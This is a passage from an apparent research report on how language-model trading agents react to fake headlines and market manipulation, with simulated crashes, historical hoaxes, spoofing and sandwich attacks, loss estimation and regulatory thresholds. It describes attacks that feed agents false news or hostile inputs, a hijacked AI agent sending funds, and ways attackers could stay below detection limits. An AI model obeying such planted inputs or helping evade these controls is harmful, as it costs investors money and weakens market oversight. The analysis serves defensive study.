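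The speed of the selling matters more than the number of shares sold. The price stops falling when value traders buy as fast as others sell, so the fall in dollars is roughly the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, gives a predicted fall of $2.50; the simulated fall was 2.6%. The 400 DeepSeek agents sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes, which gives a predicted fall of about $5.80. The rest of their 9.6% fall probably comes from orders to sell whole positions arriving in clusters while the market is thin.

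The agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping the shares, or about $624,000 on $12 million of stock. The shares were still worth $100, so most of the loss went to whoever bought them for less. An attacker could take part of it by selling short before posting the headline, and the amount would depend on how many shares the attacker could sell and buy back without moving the price too far.

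A similar loss can follow a true headline. When the stock's value really fell by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who kept their shares. Much of the damage therefore comes from how the agents sell.

### A deeper crash without an attacker

Wang and Saxena also tested large sales that were not part of an attack. Without any agents, the largest sale, 220,000 shares over five minutes, lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the US flash crash of 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3%, because falling prices made the agents sell too. Their reaction to prices added 8.1 points of damage without any false information.

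The table gives the average deepest fall for 400 agents. In the last row, rules outside the language model cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position.

| | Fake headline | 120,000 shares sold | 220,000 shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
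| DeepSeek with hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |

The hard limits removed the extra fall in the largest sale, because losing agents stopped trading before they could add to it. They worked less well against the fake headline because the first agents sold before they had lost anything, and the market still crashed in 6% of runs. A separate rule that froze new orders for ten minutes after any abrupt fall reduced the headline's effect to 1.1%. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents.

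The effect of a loss limit depends on its type. When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% halt with an automatic sale at the same loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests. Each round of forced sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

### Shared errors and mispricing

Errors by many traders cancel out only if they are different errors. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula for the variance of N traders' average error:

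variance = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's error and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors. The first term shrinks as traders join the market, but the second doesn't. In a test of seven language models, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. With 400 independent traders, the variance would be only about 0.00005.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market whose true value moved from 100 to 120 and then to 90. They measured efficiency by the average pricing error, the distance between the price and the true value. When language-model traders read neutral commentary, they kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. The researchers then gave every trader commentary that unanimously called the stated value 25% to 30% too high and told them to trade on a lower estimate. When all the traders were language models, the average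 pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

The multiple would be even larger with the neutral-commentary run as the baseline, because that run's error was lower than the random traders'. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each condition had only three runs. The commentary also told the traders what to do, so the test measures how much they obey a shared instruction as well as how much they believe false news.

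### Changing the assumptions

Wang and Saxena varied their assumptions one at a time, using DeepSeek's decisions. The table includes some of the largest changes. Each figure comes from 30 or 50 runs, so the first row differs slightly from the 92% above.

| Setting | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Fall after 220,000 shares sold: no agents | With 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
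| Original | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| λ stays constant | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Decision every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent's cycle between 60 and 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% | 9.2% | 14.1% |

Doubling the number of value traders halves the price fall in runs without agents, as expected from the division by 80. The size of a crash therefore depends heavily on how much stock the researchers assume these traders will buy. The timing of decisions matters even more for the headline attack. If agents work at different speeds, 400 of them crash the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still crash it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevents every crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

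The measured decisions add further uncertainty because the probabilities for each market state come from only nine answers. Redrawing those answers at random gave a fall of between 15.8% and 18.1% in most cases, compared with the original 17.3%. A live check, in which Luna made a separate decision for each agent using the simulated prices, gave more support to the headline result. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400.

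A model's memory of past events can also affect its decisions in a simulation. When Gemini was given a false 2013 tweet about an attack on the White House, it sold in 28% of trials, and many of its replies identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%. A simulation that used only the original wording would have underestimated Gemini's response to a new hoax.

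The number of agents needed for a crash grows with the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every headline run. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, but to cause such a crash they would all have to hold the same stock and make decisions as if they ran on the same model.

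## Real incidents: estimating losses after the event

After a real attack, investigators can't rerun the market without the false news, so they have to estimate what would have happened. They also have to decide whose losses to count, and the resulting figures for one event can differ by a factor of ten thousand.

### The Emulex press release

On 25 August 2000, a false press release about Emulex, a Californian data-storage company, said that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company, that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate a profit as a loss. The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000) names the sender as Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old who had worked for the company that distributed the release. Jakob had sold 3,000 Emulex shares short at about $80. By the day before the hoax, the price had risen above $113, leaving him more than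 $97,000 down.

The release went out at 9:30 a.m., and a news service repeated it at 10:13. Over the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares traded and the price fell by almost $61. Nasdaq then halted trading. CNNfn (2000) reported that when trading resumed that afternoon, the price rose to $130 before closing at $105.75.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in market value, previous close to lowest price | $2.52 billion |
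| Fall in market value, price before the headline to lowest price | $2.2 billion |
| Fall in market value, previous close to that day's close | About $260 million |
| Investors' losses, as stated in the criminal case | $110 million |
| Jakob's trading profit | $241,000 |
| Jakob's profit plus avoided losses and interest | $353,000 |
| Civil penalty | $102,642 |

The two largest loss figures both imply about 36 million shares and differ only in their baseline. *Hoax is a wake-up call for investors* (Ali, 2000) measures the fall from $113.06, the previous day's close, while the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) measures it from $103.94. Someone who held the stock all day lost 6.5% by Ali's baseline and gained 1.7% by the SEC's. The SEC's baseline is too low if some traders read the release between 9:30 and 10:13 and sold, and Ali's is too high if the stock was already falling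 for other reasons.

The $110 million estimate comes from the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16857* (2001), and the Los Angeles Times' *Emulex Hoax Suspect Set to Plead Guilty* (2000) gives it as an upper limit. This is high for 16 minutes of trading. If the price had fallen steadily from $103.94 to $43, the average seller would have received about $30 too little per share, or $70 million in total. If every share had sold at the low, the total would have been $140 million. For losses to reach $110 million, most sales must have happened near the low, or the estimate must use a higher baseline or include trades at other times.

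It is also a gross figure, because it leaves out the gains of the people who bought those 2.3 million shares. They gained, at least on paper, about what the sellers lost, and CNNfn reported that Nasdaq had no power to cancel the trades. Jakob made only about 0.2% of the investors' losses. He made $54,000 by buying back his borrowed shares as the price fell, then $186,000 by buying 3,500 more and selling them three days later.

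In its settlement, the SEC (2001) added the $97,000 that Jakob would have lost on his short position without the hoax. The $353,000 therefore measures how much better off the hoax left him. In the criminal case, he agreed to pay victims more than $100 million, although the authorities had frozen only about $400,000 of his assets. Court payments can differ this much because they serve different purposes. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Restitution Case Law* summarises a ruling that restitution compensates victims while forfeiture punishes the wrongdoer. In the case behind that ruling, the victims' losses were more than 20 times the forfeited profit.

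None of these records separates automated sellers from human ones. To test how newer systems would respond, Wang and Saxena showed the Emulex release to the three language models in their market simulation, and all three sold their entire position.

### The hacked Associated Press account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to the Reuters article *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013), the S&P 500 fell 0.93% in three minutes. Reuters multiplied that by the index's total value of about $14.6 trillion to get a loss of $136.5 billion.

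Other published figures are $134 billion in Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* and $121 billion in WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues*. A week after the hoax, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, discussed it with exchanges and traders. In the CFTC's transcript, *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2013), the chair puts the fall at $100 billion and 11 index points, while Reuters reported 14.6 points. All these figures are estimates of the same brief fall in paper value, not of what investors lost by trading.

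Futures data give a rough estimate of the trading losses. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, fell from 1573 to 1557 and returned to 1573 within five minutes. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) reported that more than 620,000 contracts changed hands in three minutes. Each contract gains or loses $50 per index point. If the average seller sold 8 points too low, half the fall, the sellers lost about $250 million, less than 0.2% of Reuters' figure. The estimate leaves out shares and other contracts. It also overstates lasting losses, because the buyers gained the same amount and some traders both sold and bought back during the fall.

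The recovery did not help everyone. At the CFTC's meeting, Commissioner Bart Chilton gave the example of investors with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price drops to a set level. Those investors may not have bought back in before the rebound. Fortune (2013) concluded that it was hard to tell who had lost money.

Observers disagree about the role of automated traders. Joe Saluzzi, a critic of high-speed trading quoted in Dawn, blamed computers for the speed of the fall. Eric Hunsader of the market-data firm Nanex told Fortune that high-frequency traders first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most algorithms respond within milliseconds. He concluded that people probably made the first trades and that algorithms joined in once prices were falling. A participant in the CFTC's meeting also thought the delay was too long for programs that trade on tweets.

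Both accounts could be right, since trading programs may have done most of the selling without processing the tweet. In that case, people misled by the false news sold first, and the programs then reacted to the fall in prices. To divide the loss between people and programs, investigators would need to know who placed each order and what triggered it.

The hackers may have made no money from trading. In 2016, US prosecutors charged two members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, with a conspiracy that included the hoax. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* mentions no trading profit from the hoax. An estimate based on the attackers' gain would therefore put the damage at or near zero.

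### Spoofing cases

Spoofing losses are harder to estimate than losses from false news because each manipulation may last less than a second and move the price by only a tick or two.

In 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, used a program that placed a small genuine order on one side of the market and large orders on the other, which it cancelled within a fraction of a second. The large orders moved the price towards the small one, partly because other firms' algorithms reacted to them. Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks, and in 2015 a jury convicted him. US sentencing rules let a court use the offender's gain in place of the victims' loss when it can't reasonably determine the loss. The gain is easier to calculate because it can be worked out from one trader's records, but the court still has to decide which trades depended on false orders.

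Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini contracts from his home in London, admitted in 2016 to spoofing that had earned him at least $12.8 million over several years. He made about $880,000 on 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, when US shares briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars. US authorities alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash, a claim some researchers dispute. The payments he agreed to were based on his gains, not on the fall in the market.

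JPMorgan agreed in 2020 to pay about $920 million over spoofing in precious metals and US government bonds. The total consisted of $311.7 million in compensation for other traders' losses, $172.0 million in repaid profits and a $436.4 million penalty. The other traders' estimated losses were thus about 1.8 times the bank's gain.

Such an estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose a spoofer's false buy orders raise the price of gold from $1,800.00 to $1,800.20 an ounce. The spoofer sells ten contracts of 100 ounces each at the higher price, and other traders sell another 90 contracts before the price falls back.

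| Trades counted | Assumed price without the false orders | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| The spoofer's 10 contracts | $1,800.00 | $200 |
| The spoofer's 10 contracts | $1,800.10 | $100 |
| All 100 contracts | $1,800.00 | $2,000 |

The second row assumes that the price would have risen by ten cents anyway. In the third row, $1,800 of the buyers' loss went to honest sellers who happened to trade at the right moment. The loss is ten times the gain if we count all the buyers but only the spoofer's own profit.

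### Recomputing a sandwich trade

On a blockchain, a victim's trade can often be recalculated exactly. Many people exchange one token for another through a pool, a program that holds both tokens and sets the price by formula. In a sandwich attack, an attacker who expects someone to buy a token buys it just before them, which raises the price, and sells just after. The attack exploits an order the victim has already chosen to place, so it does not have to mislead a forecasting model.

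In a constant-product pool, the amount of token A multiplied by the amount of token B stays the same after every trade. *Equal Opportunity* (2025) uses a pool with a product of 1,800 and no fees. A victim wants to buy 15 of token A.

| Step | A in the pool | B in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75 | 24 |
| Attacker pays 6 B for 15 A | 60 | 30 |
| Victim pays 10 B for 15 A | 45 | 40 |
| Attacker sells 15 A for 10 B | 60 | 30 |

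Without the attacker, the victim would have moved the pool directly from the first row to the second, paying 6 B. The damage is therefore 4 B, or $800 at the paper's price of $200 per B, and the attacker's profit is the same.

The two amounts don't match if the victim fixes the amount to spend instead of the amount to buy. For a payment of d tokens of B into a pool that holds x of A and y of B,

tokens of A received = x × d ÷ (y + d).

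A victim who spends 6 B gets 75 × 6 ÷ 30 = 15 A without the attack and 60 × 6 ÷ 36 = 10 A with it, a loss of 5 A, or $500. The attacker then sells 15 A for about 8.31 B, for a profit of 2.31 B, or $462. The remaining $38 of the victim's loss stays in the pool and belongs to whoever supplied its tokens.

Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, calculated the loss from an attack on a trade on the Ethereum blockchain on 10 May 2025. The buyer spent 0.83 ether and received 157.4 million RATO tokens. Without the attacker, the same payment would have bought 167.1 million, so the buyer lost 5.8% of the tokens to the attack. Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, describe a far larger loss, in which a trader exchanged 220,000 USDC in March 2025 and received only about 5,000 USDT. Both tokens are meant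 to be worth one dollar, so the trader lost almost $215,000.

The recomputation still assumes that nobody else would have traded differently without the attacker. In the example above, the pool initially sells A for about $64 when A is worth $100 elsewhere. Another trader might have bought A at that price before the victim did, and the victim would then have paid more even without a sandwich attack.

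### Counting sandwiches

Recomputing one trade is simple, but finding all the attacks requires rules that distinguish them from ordinary trading. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) searched six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026 for sandwich attacks on trades that had some protection, such as a private route that hides pending orders. To count as a sandwich, the attacker had to buy and resell nearly the same amount in one pool, with someone else's purchase in between. To exclude ordinary high-frequency trading, the study kept only bots that made at least 100 sandwiches, profited on at least 60% of them, and did at least a quarter of their trading through them.

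| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots | Profit before fees | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $383.4 million | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $901,069 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $622,358 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $3,031 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | 0 | – | – |

These figures are the attackers' profits, which are a poor measure of the victims' losses. On Ethereum, 59% of the profit went to fees, and that money also came from the victims. On Solana, 12% of attacks made no profit even before fees, although the victims may still have paid more. In 36% of Solana cases, several purchases fell between the attacker's two trades. Heimbach and colleagues counted every buyer as a victim in these cases but couldn't tell which one the attacker had targeted. All those buyers may have paid too much, so identifying the target matters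 less for measuring damage than for explaining the attack.

Some attackers on Base couldn't see pending orders and relied on victims who traded very predictably. Any automated trader that follows a regular pattern faces this risk, even if its data are accurate and its orders are private.

Looser rules can greatly inflate the count of attacks. Gogol and colleagues studied five rollups, which are cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, from January to September 2025. More than 95% of the trade patterns that looked like sandwiches failed their checks for economic sense. They treat a first purchase about half the size of the victim's as one sign of a real attack. That rule doesn't hold in the fee-free pool above, where an attacker makes about 1.37 B by spending 3 B but 2.31 B by matching the victim's 6 B. Their profit estimates use the same approximation, so the researchers may have rejected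 some real attacks.

They also looked for attacks only within a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at one time. Such a search would miss the attacks that Heimbach and colleagues found on Base, about 30 a day for eight days in February 2025, because each was spread over more than one block. Both studies still found that sandwiches were rare on rollups, and Heimbach and colleagues found none by persistent attackers on Arbitrum.

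In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) estimated how much victims lost and attackers gained on private Ethereum trades in November and December 2024. Victims lost $409,237 in 2,932 attacks, and attackers gained $293,786, or 72% of that. The median loss was $27. The largest profit from a single attack was $37,965, but no victim lost more than $2,745. Few attacks had more than one victim, so some of that profit probably came from elsewhere, or the data contain an error. Leaving out that attack reduces the attackers' share to about 63%.

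The attackers' gain in those two months is almost half of what Heimbach and colleagues found on Ethereum in three years. The two studies used different rules for which attacks to count, which probably explains most of the gap.

Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that Ethereum users would have to pay nearly $7.2 million a month in extra fees to protect their trades by guaranteeing places in the first quarter of each block. Adding this to the sandwich losses would mix the cost of avoiding harm with losses from it.

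### Theft from an agent's wallet

In March 2025, an attacker gained access to the control panel of AIXBT, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and used it to make the agent send away 55.5 ether, then worth a little over $100,000. The loss is easy to measure because the blockchain recorded the transfer and the agent would otherwise have kept the ether. But the loss isn't evidence about the agent's trading, because the attacker didn't need to change a forecast or a decision to buy an asset.

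Na and colleagues report that agents in live use have had two kinds of six-figure losses. In some cases, hostile inputs led an agent to transfer funds to an attacker. In another, an agent lost money through an action that no safeguard prevented, which can happen without an attacker. Neither kind of loss measures the cost of misled trading, where an agent buys or sells a real asset at a bad time because of false information.

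Theft and misled trading can overlap. An attacker could create a worthless token and use fake news to make an agent buy $100,000 of it from the attacker. The blockchain would record an ordinary purchase, but the effect would be the same as stealing the $100,000. If the fake news instead led the agent to buy $100,000 of ether, which then fell by 10%, the damage would depend on what the agent would have done without the news.

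### Losses that nobody notices

The recorded cases are a biased sample of attacks. The Emulex hoax and the false Associated Press tweet each caused a sudden fall, and an official denial soon exposed them. A false story that costs one fund 1% over a month produces neither a sudden fall nor a denial. Michael Gorham, who had spent 18 years at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, told the CFTC's meeting that false rumours of the president's assassination used to reach the market a couple of times a year. He knew of no case where anyone had traced one to its source.

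Another participant suggested looking for accounts that repeatedly profit from false news. This might catch a persistent manipulator, but it would miss someone who attacks only once or a hacker who never trades.

Even victims whose losses are on public record may not know about them. Mancino and Rezzoli found that more than nine in ten first-time sandwich victims made another transaction within 60 days, many of them on the same day. Most probably either hadn't noticed the attack or regarded it as a normal cost of trading. About 37% switched to private trading within 60 days. Many of these victims may have noticed the attack, but some would probably have switched anyway, since private transactions rose from 32% to 50% of all Ethereum transactions between November 2024 and February 2025.

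When small losses go unrecorded, the average loss looks too high and the total too low. Suppose 1,000 attacks cost their victims $500 each and go unnoticed, while one attack costs $1 million and makes the news. The record contains only the $1 million attack, but the true total is $1.5 million and the true average is about $1,500. Legal reporting thresholds can widen the gap by keeping small losses out of official records even when victims notice them.

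## When a measured loss counts as harm

A harm threshold is a cut-off above which someone treats a measured effect as harm, an incident or a reason to stop trading. A legal reporting threshold is one example. Researchers, investors, exchanges and governments set different thresholds for different purposes, so the same loss can count as harm under one threshold but not another.

| Threshold | Who sets it | Purpose | What it depends on |
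|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance, usually at 5% | Researchers | Avoid mistaking chance for an effect | Size of the effect and amount of data |
| Minimum attack success rate | Developers and security testers | Decide which weaknesses to fix | Changed decisions |
| A profit becomes a loss | Researchers and owners | Show that an attack matters commercially | Money |
| Return below a benchmark | Investors | Decide whether to keep using a system | Money, compared with the market |
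| Drawdown or position limit | Fund managers and brokers | Prevent larger losses | Money at risk |
| Market pause | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | Give traders time to react to a sudden move | Price |
| Reportable incident | Lawmakers and regulators | Alert authorities and limit the spread | Disruption, money and cause |

### Thresholds for researchers and investors

Whether a loss is statistically significant depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the loss. If the returns of identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 770 clean and 770 attacked runs are enough to make a loss of 0.2 points significant, although few owners would care about a loss that small.

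Using a minimum success rate to judge harm can flag harmless attacks and miss expensive ones. In the tests by Na and colleagues, a 20% cut-off would flag the fabricated news articles, even though they slightly raised the account's final value on average. If success means changing the agent's view of a stock's direction, the same cut-off would miss an attack that removes the protection against losses from an options trade without changing that view.

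Two attacks can do almost the same damage but differ in whether they push returns below a benchmark. False news and hidden instructions each lowered the return of Na and colleagues' voting team by about 12 points, but only the hidden instructions pushed it below the buy-and-hold return.

Drawdown and position limits are meant to stop a loss from growing, so a firm needs to enforce them outside the language model. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found that none enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. However, none of the seven includes code for placing orders, so a firm would have to write that code and could add limits there. Even an enforced drawdown limit can't detect an attack that keeps a system out of a rising market, because an account in cash doesn't lose value.

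### An alarm for losing years

An owner who can't rerun the year without an attack might treat any losing year as a warning. Suppose a system's yearly returns follow a normal distribution with an average of 16% and a standard deviation of 15%. A losing year is one with a return more than 16 ÷ 15 = 1.07 standard deviations below the average, which happens 14% of the time. An attack that lowers the average by 3.7 percentage points, to 12.3%, raises the chance of a losing year to 21%.

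A test that treats any losing year as a sign of attack misses 79% of attacked years and gives a false alarm in one of every seven clean years. If one year in ten includes an attack, a losing year raises the probability of an attack only from 10% to about 14%.

Moving the cut-off doesn't help much:

| Alarm sounds if the return is below | Clean year | Attacked year |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 50% | 60% |
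| 8% | 30% | 39% |
| 0% | 14% | 21% |
| −10% | 4% | 7% |

The two probabilities differ by at most about 10 percentage points, wherever the owner sets the cut-off. Waiting for more data is impractical too. Even if the owner knew the true clean average and the attack recurred every year, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 100 years of returns to have an 80% chance of detecting the damage.

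The example also shows why turning a profit into a loss is a poor definition of harm. The attack lowers the return by 3.7 percentage points every year, but it turns a profit into a loss only in the years when the clean return would have been between 0% and 3.7%, which is about 6% of them.

A better alarm compares the system with a second copy that reads a separate news or price feed. If the two copies' yearly returns have a correlation of 0.98, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 3 points. An alarm set to go off when the main system trails the copy by at least 3 points would do so in 16% of clean years and 59% of attacked ones. The copy can trade with virtual money. The comparison doesn't help detect the attack if the attacker's story reaches both feeds.

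### When US exchanges pause a stock

The Limit Up-Limit Down plan (LULD) protects traders in US shares from sudden price moves. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how it works. During regular hours, each stock has a reference price, which is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. Trades can't take place outside a band around that price:

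- **Large stocks and some exchange-traded products above $3:** 5% either way, doubled in the last 25 minutes of the day.
- **Other stocks above $3:** 10%.
- **Stocks from $0.75 to $3:** 20%.
- **Stocks below $0.75:** 75% or 15 cents, whichever is smaller.

When the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best bid rises to the upper one, a 15-second countdown begins. If the quote is still at the limit when the countdown ends, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. In 2025 the countdown began 97,195 times and led to 10,763 pauses, up from 8,787 in 2024. The plan doesn't cover options.

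The test for pausing trading depends only on price. Exchanges don't have to determine whether false news, true news or a mistaken order caused a fall, and they don't add up the losses. A moderate fall can therefore do a lot of damage without triggering a pause. The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 lowered the S&P 500 by 0.93%, far less than the 5% band for a large stock.

A moving reference price also lets a stock fall a long way if it falls steadily. Suppose a large stock drops by 1% a minute, with trades evenly spaced. Its price stays about 2.5% below the average of the previous five minutes. The reference price can lag slightly further behind, since it changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. But the gap stays below 5%, so the stock can lose nearly 10% in ten minutes without a pause. Heavy selling can narrow the gap because the average gives every trade equal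 weight, so a burst of trades at low prices pulls the reference price down. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the pause never began in the 300 runs with a fake headline.

Different limits apply at night. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that major US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price limits for trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. For most stocks, each limit must also be at least $3 from those prices, so a $10 stock could fall 30%.

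The overnight band doesn't move with the price, so it stops a slow slide as well as a sudden one. But it is four times as wide as the daytime band for a large stock, and reaching it doesn't automatically start a pause. The exchange can choose to halt the stock, in which case trading doesn't resume that night. Brokers' overnight trading made up only 0.8% of US volume in the spring of 2026, and in a market that thin, a few misled programs could move a price a long way.

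### Cancelling a trade after the event

Exchanges can also cancel trades at prices that are obviously wrong. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* sets out the rule for trades that brokers make off the exchanges. (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees US brokers.) IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule*, from one of the exchanges, uses the same percentages. They normally measure the distance from the last trade before the one under review:

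| Share price or event | Regular hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| $25 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The regular-hours figures apply only to stocks without LULD bands. If a stock has bands, officials can cancel a regular-hours trade only in special cases, such as when the trade occurred during a halt or when a technical fault sent an order outside the band.

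This is mainly a price test, but the cause can matter. When officials review trades in fewer than five stocks, they may also consider company news, system failures and whether trading had recently stopped. They usually act within 30 minutes.

The rule works better for a single absurd price than for sustained selling. Suppose a stock trades at $100 and the next trade, overnight, is at $85. The price is inside the 20% band, but it breaches the 6% guideline, so officials would normally cancel the trade. If the stock instead fell to $85 in steps of 3%, no single step would breach the guideline.

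The trade at $85 would also stand if 20 or more stocks fell together, because the cut-off would rise to 30%. FINRA explains that when very many trades are involved, traders may need to know immediately that their trades are final. Because of the higher cut-off, a victim can be less likely to get a trade cancelled when an attack affects more of the market.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) describes Nasdaq's plan to apply its own rules on erroneous trades to the overnight session. Those rules will matter more overnight than during the day, when the LULD price bands replace most reviews of such trades.

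### Limits before an order reaches the market

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced the market access rule. Brokers that connect customers or their own traders to an exchange must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like accidental duplicates.

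The rule sets no dollar amount for the limits. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says brokers must set them using "reasonable business judgment", based on each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and be able to justify the figure. The limits must stay under the broker's direct control, so a trading agent can't raise its own limit.

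These limits depend on the money at risk and the details of each order, not on whether false information prompted it. Suppose a fund has a $10 million limit and its agent spends $2 million on a stock because of a fake takeover story. The order goes through because it is within the fund's limit, normal in size and close to the market price. The rule is there to protect the broker and the market from orders customers can't pay for, so it doesn't prevent losses from a customer's bad decisions.

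FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists common failures by brokers, including limits that don't suit the firm's business or have no written justification. Some brokers also run separate control systems and never look at a customer's activity as a whole. An attacker could exploit that gap by splitting a large purchase into small orders. FINRA recommends tracking the combined effect of successive small orders on the price.

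### Major incidents under EU law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines which incidents are major. The incident must affect critical services, such as computer systems that support an important function or financial services that need a licence. It must also either involve a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses, or meet at least two of these six tests:

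- **Clients and transactions:** for example, it affects more than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions.
- **Reputation:** for example, the media report it or several clients complain repeatedly.
- **Duration:** it lasts more than 24 hours or takes a critical service offline for more than two hours.
- **Geography:** it affects at least two EU countries.
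- **Data:** it harms the business by making data unavailable, untrustworthy, inaccurate or public.
- **Cost:** it costs the firm more than €100,000.

The definition thus depends on cause and disruption as well as money. If an intruder breaks into a fund's trading system and alters its price feed, the incident can be major even if the fund loses nothing. But if someone posts a false story on social media, and the fund's agent reads it and loses €2 million, the attacker hasn't entered the fund's systems. The fund would then have to show that the incident affected a critical service and met two of the six tests. It is unclear whether a false public post can meet those conditions.

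The cost test may not cover losses on bad trades, because they aren't on the regulation's list of costs. The list includes stolen assets, staff costs, compensation to customers, legal advice and "forgone revenues", which might cover some missed profits. Firms must count the full cost even if they later recover the money. A theft of €120,000 therefore exceeds the limit even if the firm gets €100,000 back.

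DORA also requires fast reporting. *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the deadline as four hours after a firm classifies an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after it becomes aware of it. The regulation accepts estimates, but few firms could run enough backtests in that time to estimate the trading damage.

### How losses stay below a threshold

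An owner who is still making a profit has little reason to look for an attack. Rizvani and colleagues' trading system made money after both the average attack and the worst one, so neither would have triggered an alarm set to detect losses. In the example with normal returns, the owner of an attacked system makes a profit in almost four years out of five.

Small losses can add up without any of them crossing a limit. An attack that takes 0.02% from an account each trading day costs about 5% a year, but it would hardly ever trigger a daily loss limit of 2%. DORA partly deals with this by treating repeated incidents as one if at least two happen within six months, they seem to have the same cause, and together they meet the definition of a major incident. Three incidents that cost €40,000 each could together meet the cost threshold. But this only works if the firm notices the incidents and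 recognises their common cause, and the provision doesn't apply to the smallest firms.

No similar provision adds up losses across different firms. If one false story costs 200 firms €50,000 each, the total is €10 million, but no single firm's loss passes the cost test. Each firm may also regard its loss as an ordinary bad trade. Without reports of these small losses, an authority can't see the pattern.

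A fixed sum also matters more to a small firm than to a large one. A loss of €100,000 is a tenth of a €1 million fund's capital but only 0.001% of a €10 billion fund's. A 3.7% loss exceeds the cost threshold only if the fund has more than about €2.7 million. For clients, DORA uses both a percentage and a fixed number, so that an incident affecting many customers of a very large firm still counts even if they are a small percentage of its clients. Using both kinds of limit for cost would catch serious losses at small firms as well as large sums lost by large firms.

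Attackers can also plan around limits they know. The LULD percentages and DORA's €100,000 threshold are public. A broker's order limits are private, but an attacker could find them by seeing which orders go through. Attackers could avoid research filters in the same way. Heimbach and colleagues counted only bots with at least 100 sandwich attacks, so an attacker who replaced each bot after 99 would not appear in their totals. Some attackers may instead want to cross a limit, because triggering other traders' stop-loss orders can push the price further in their favour.

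### Why thresholds are still useful

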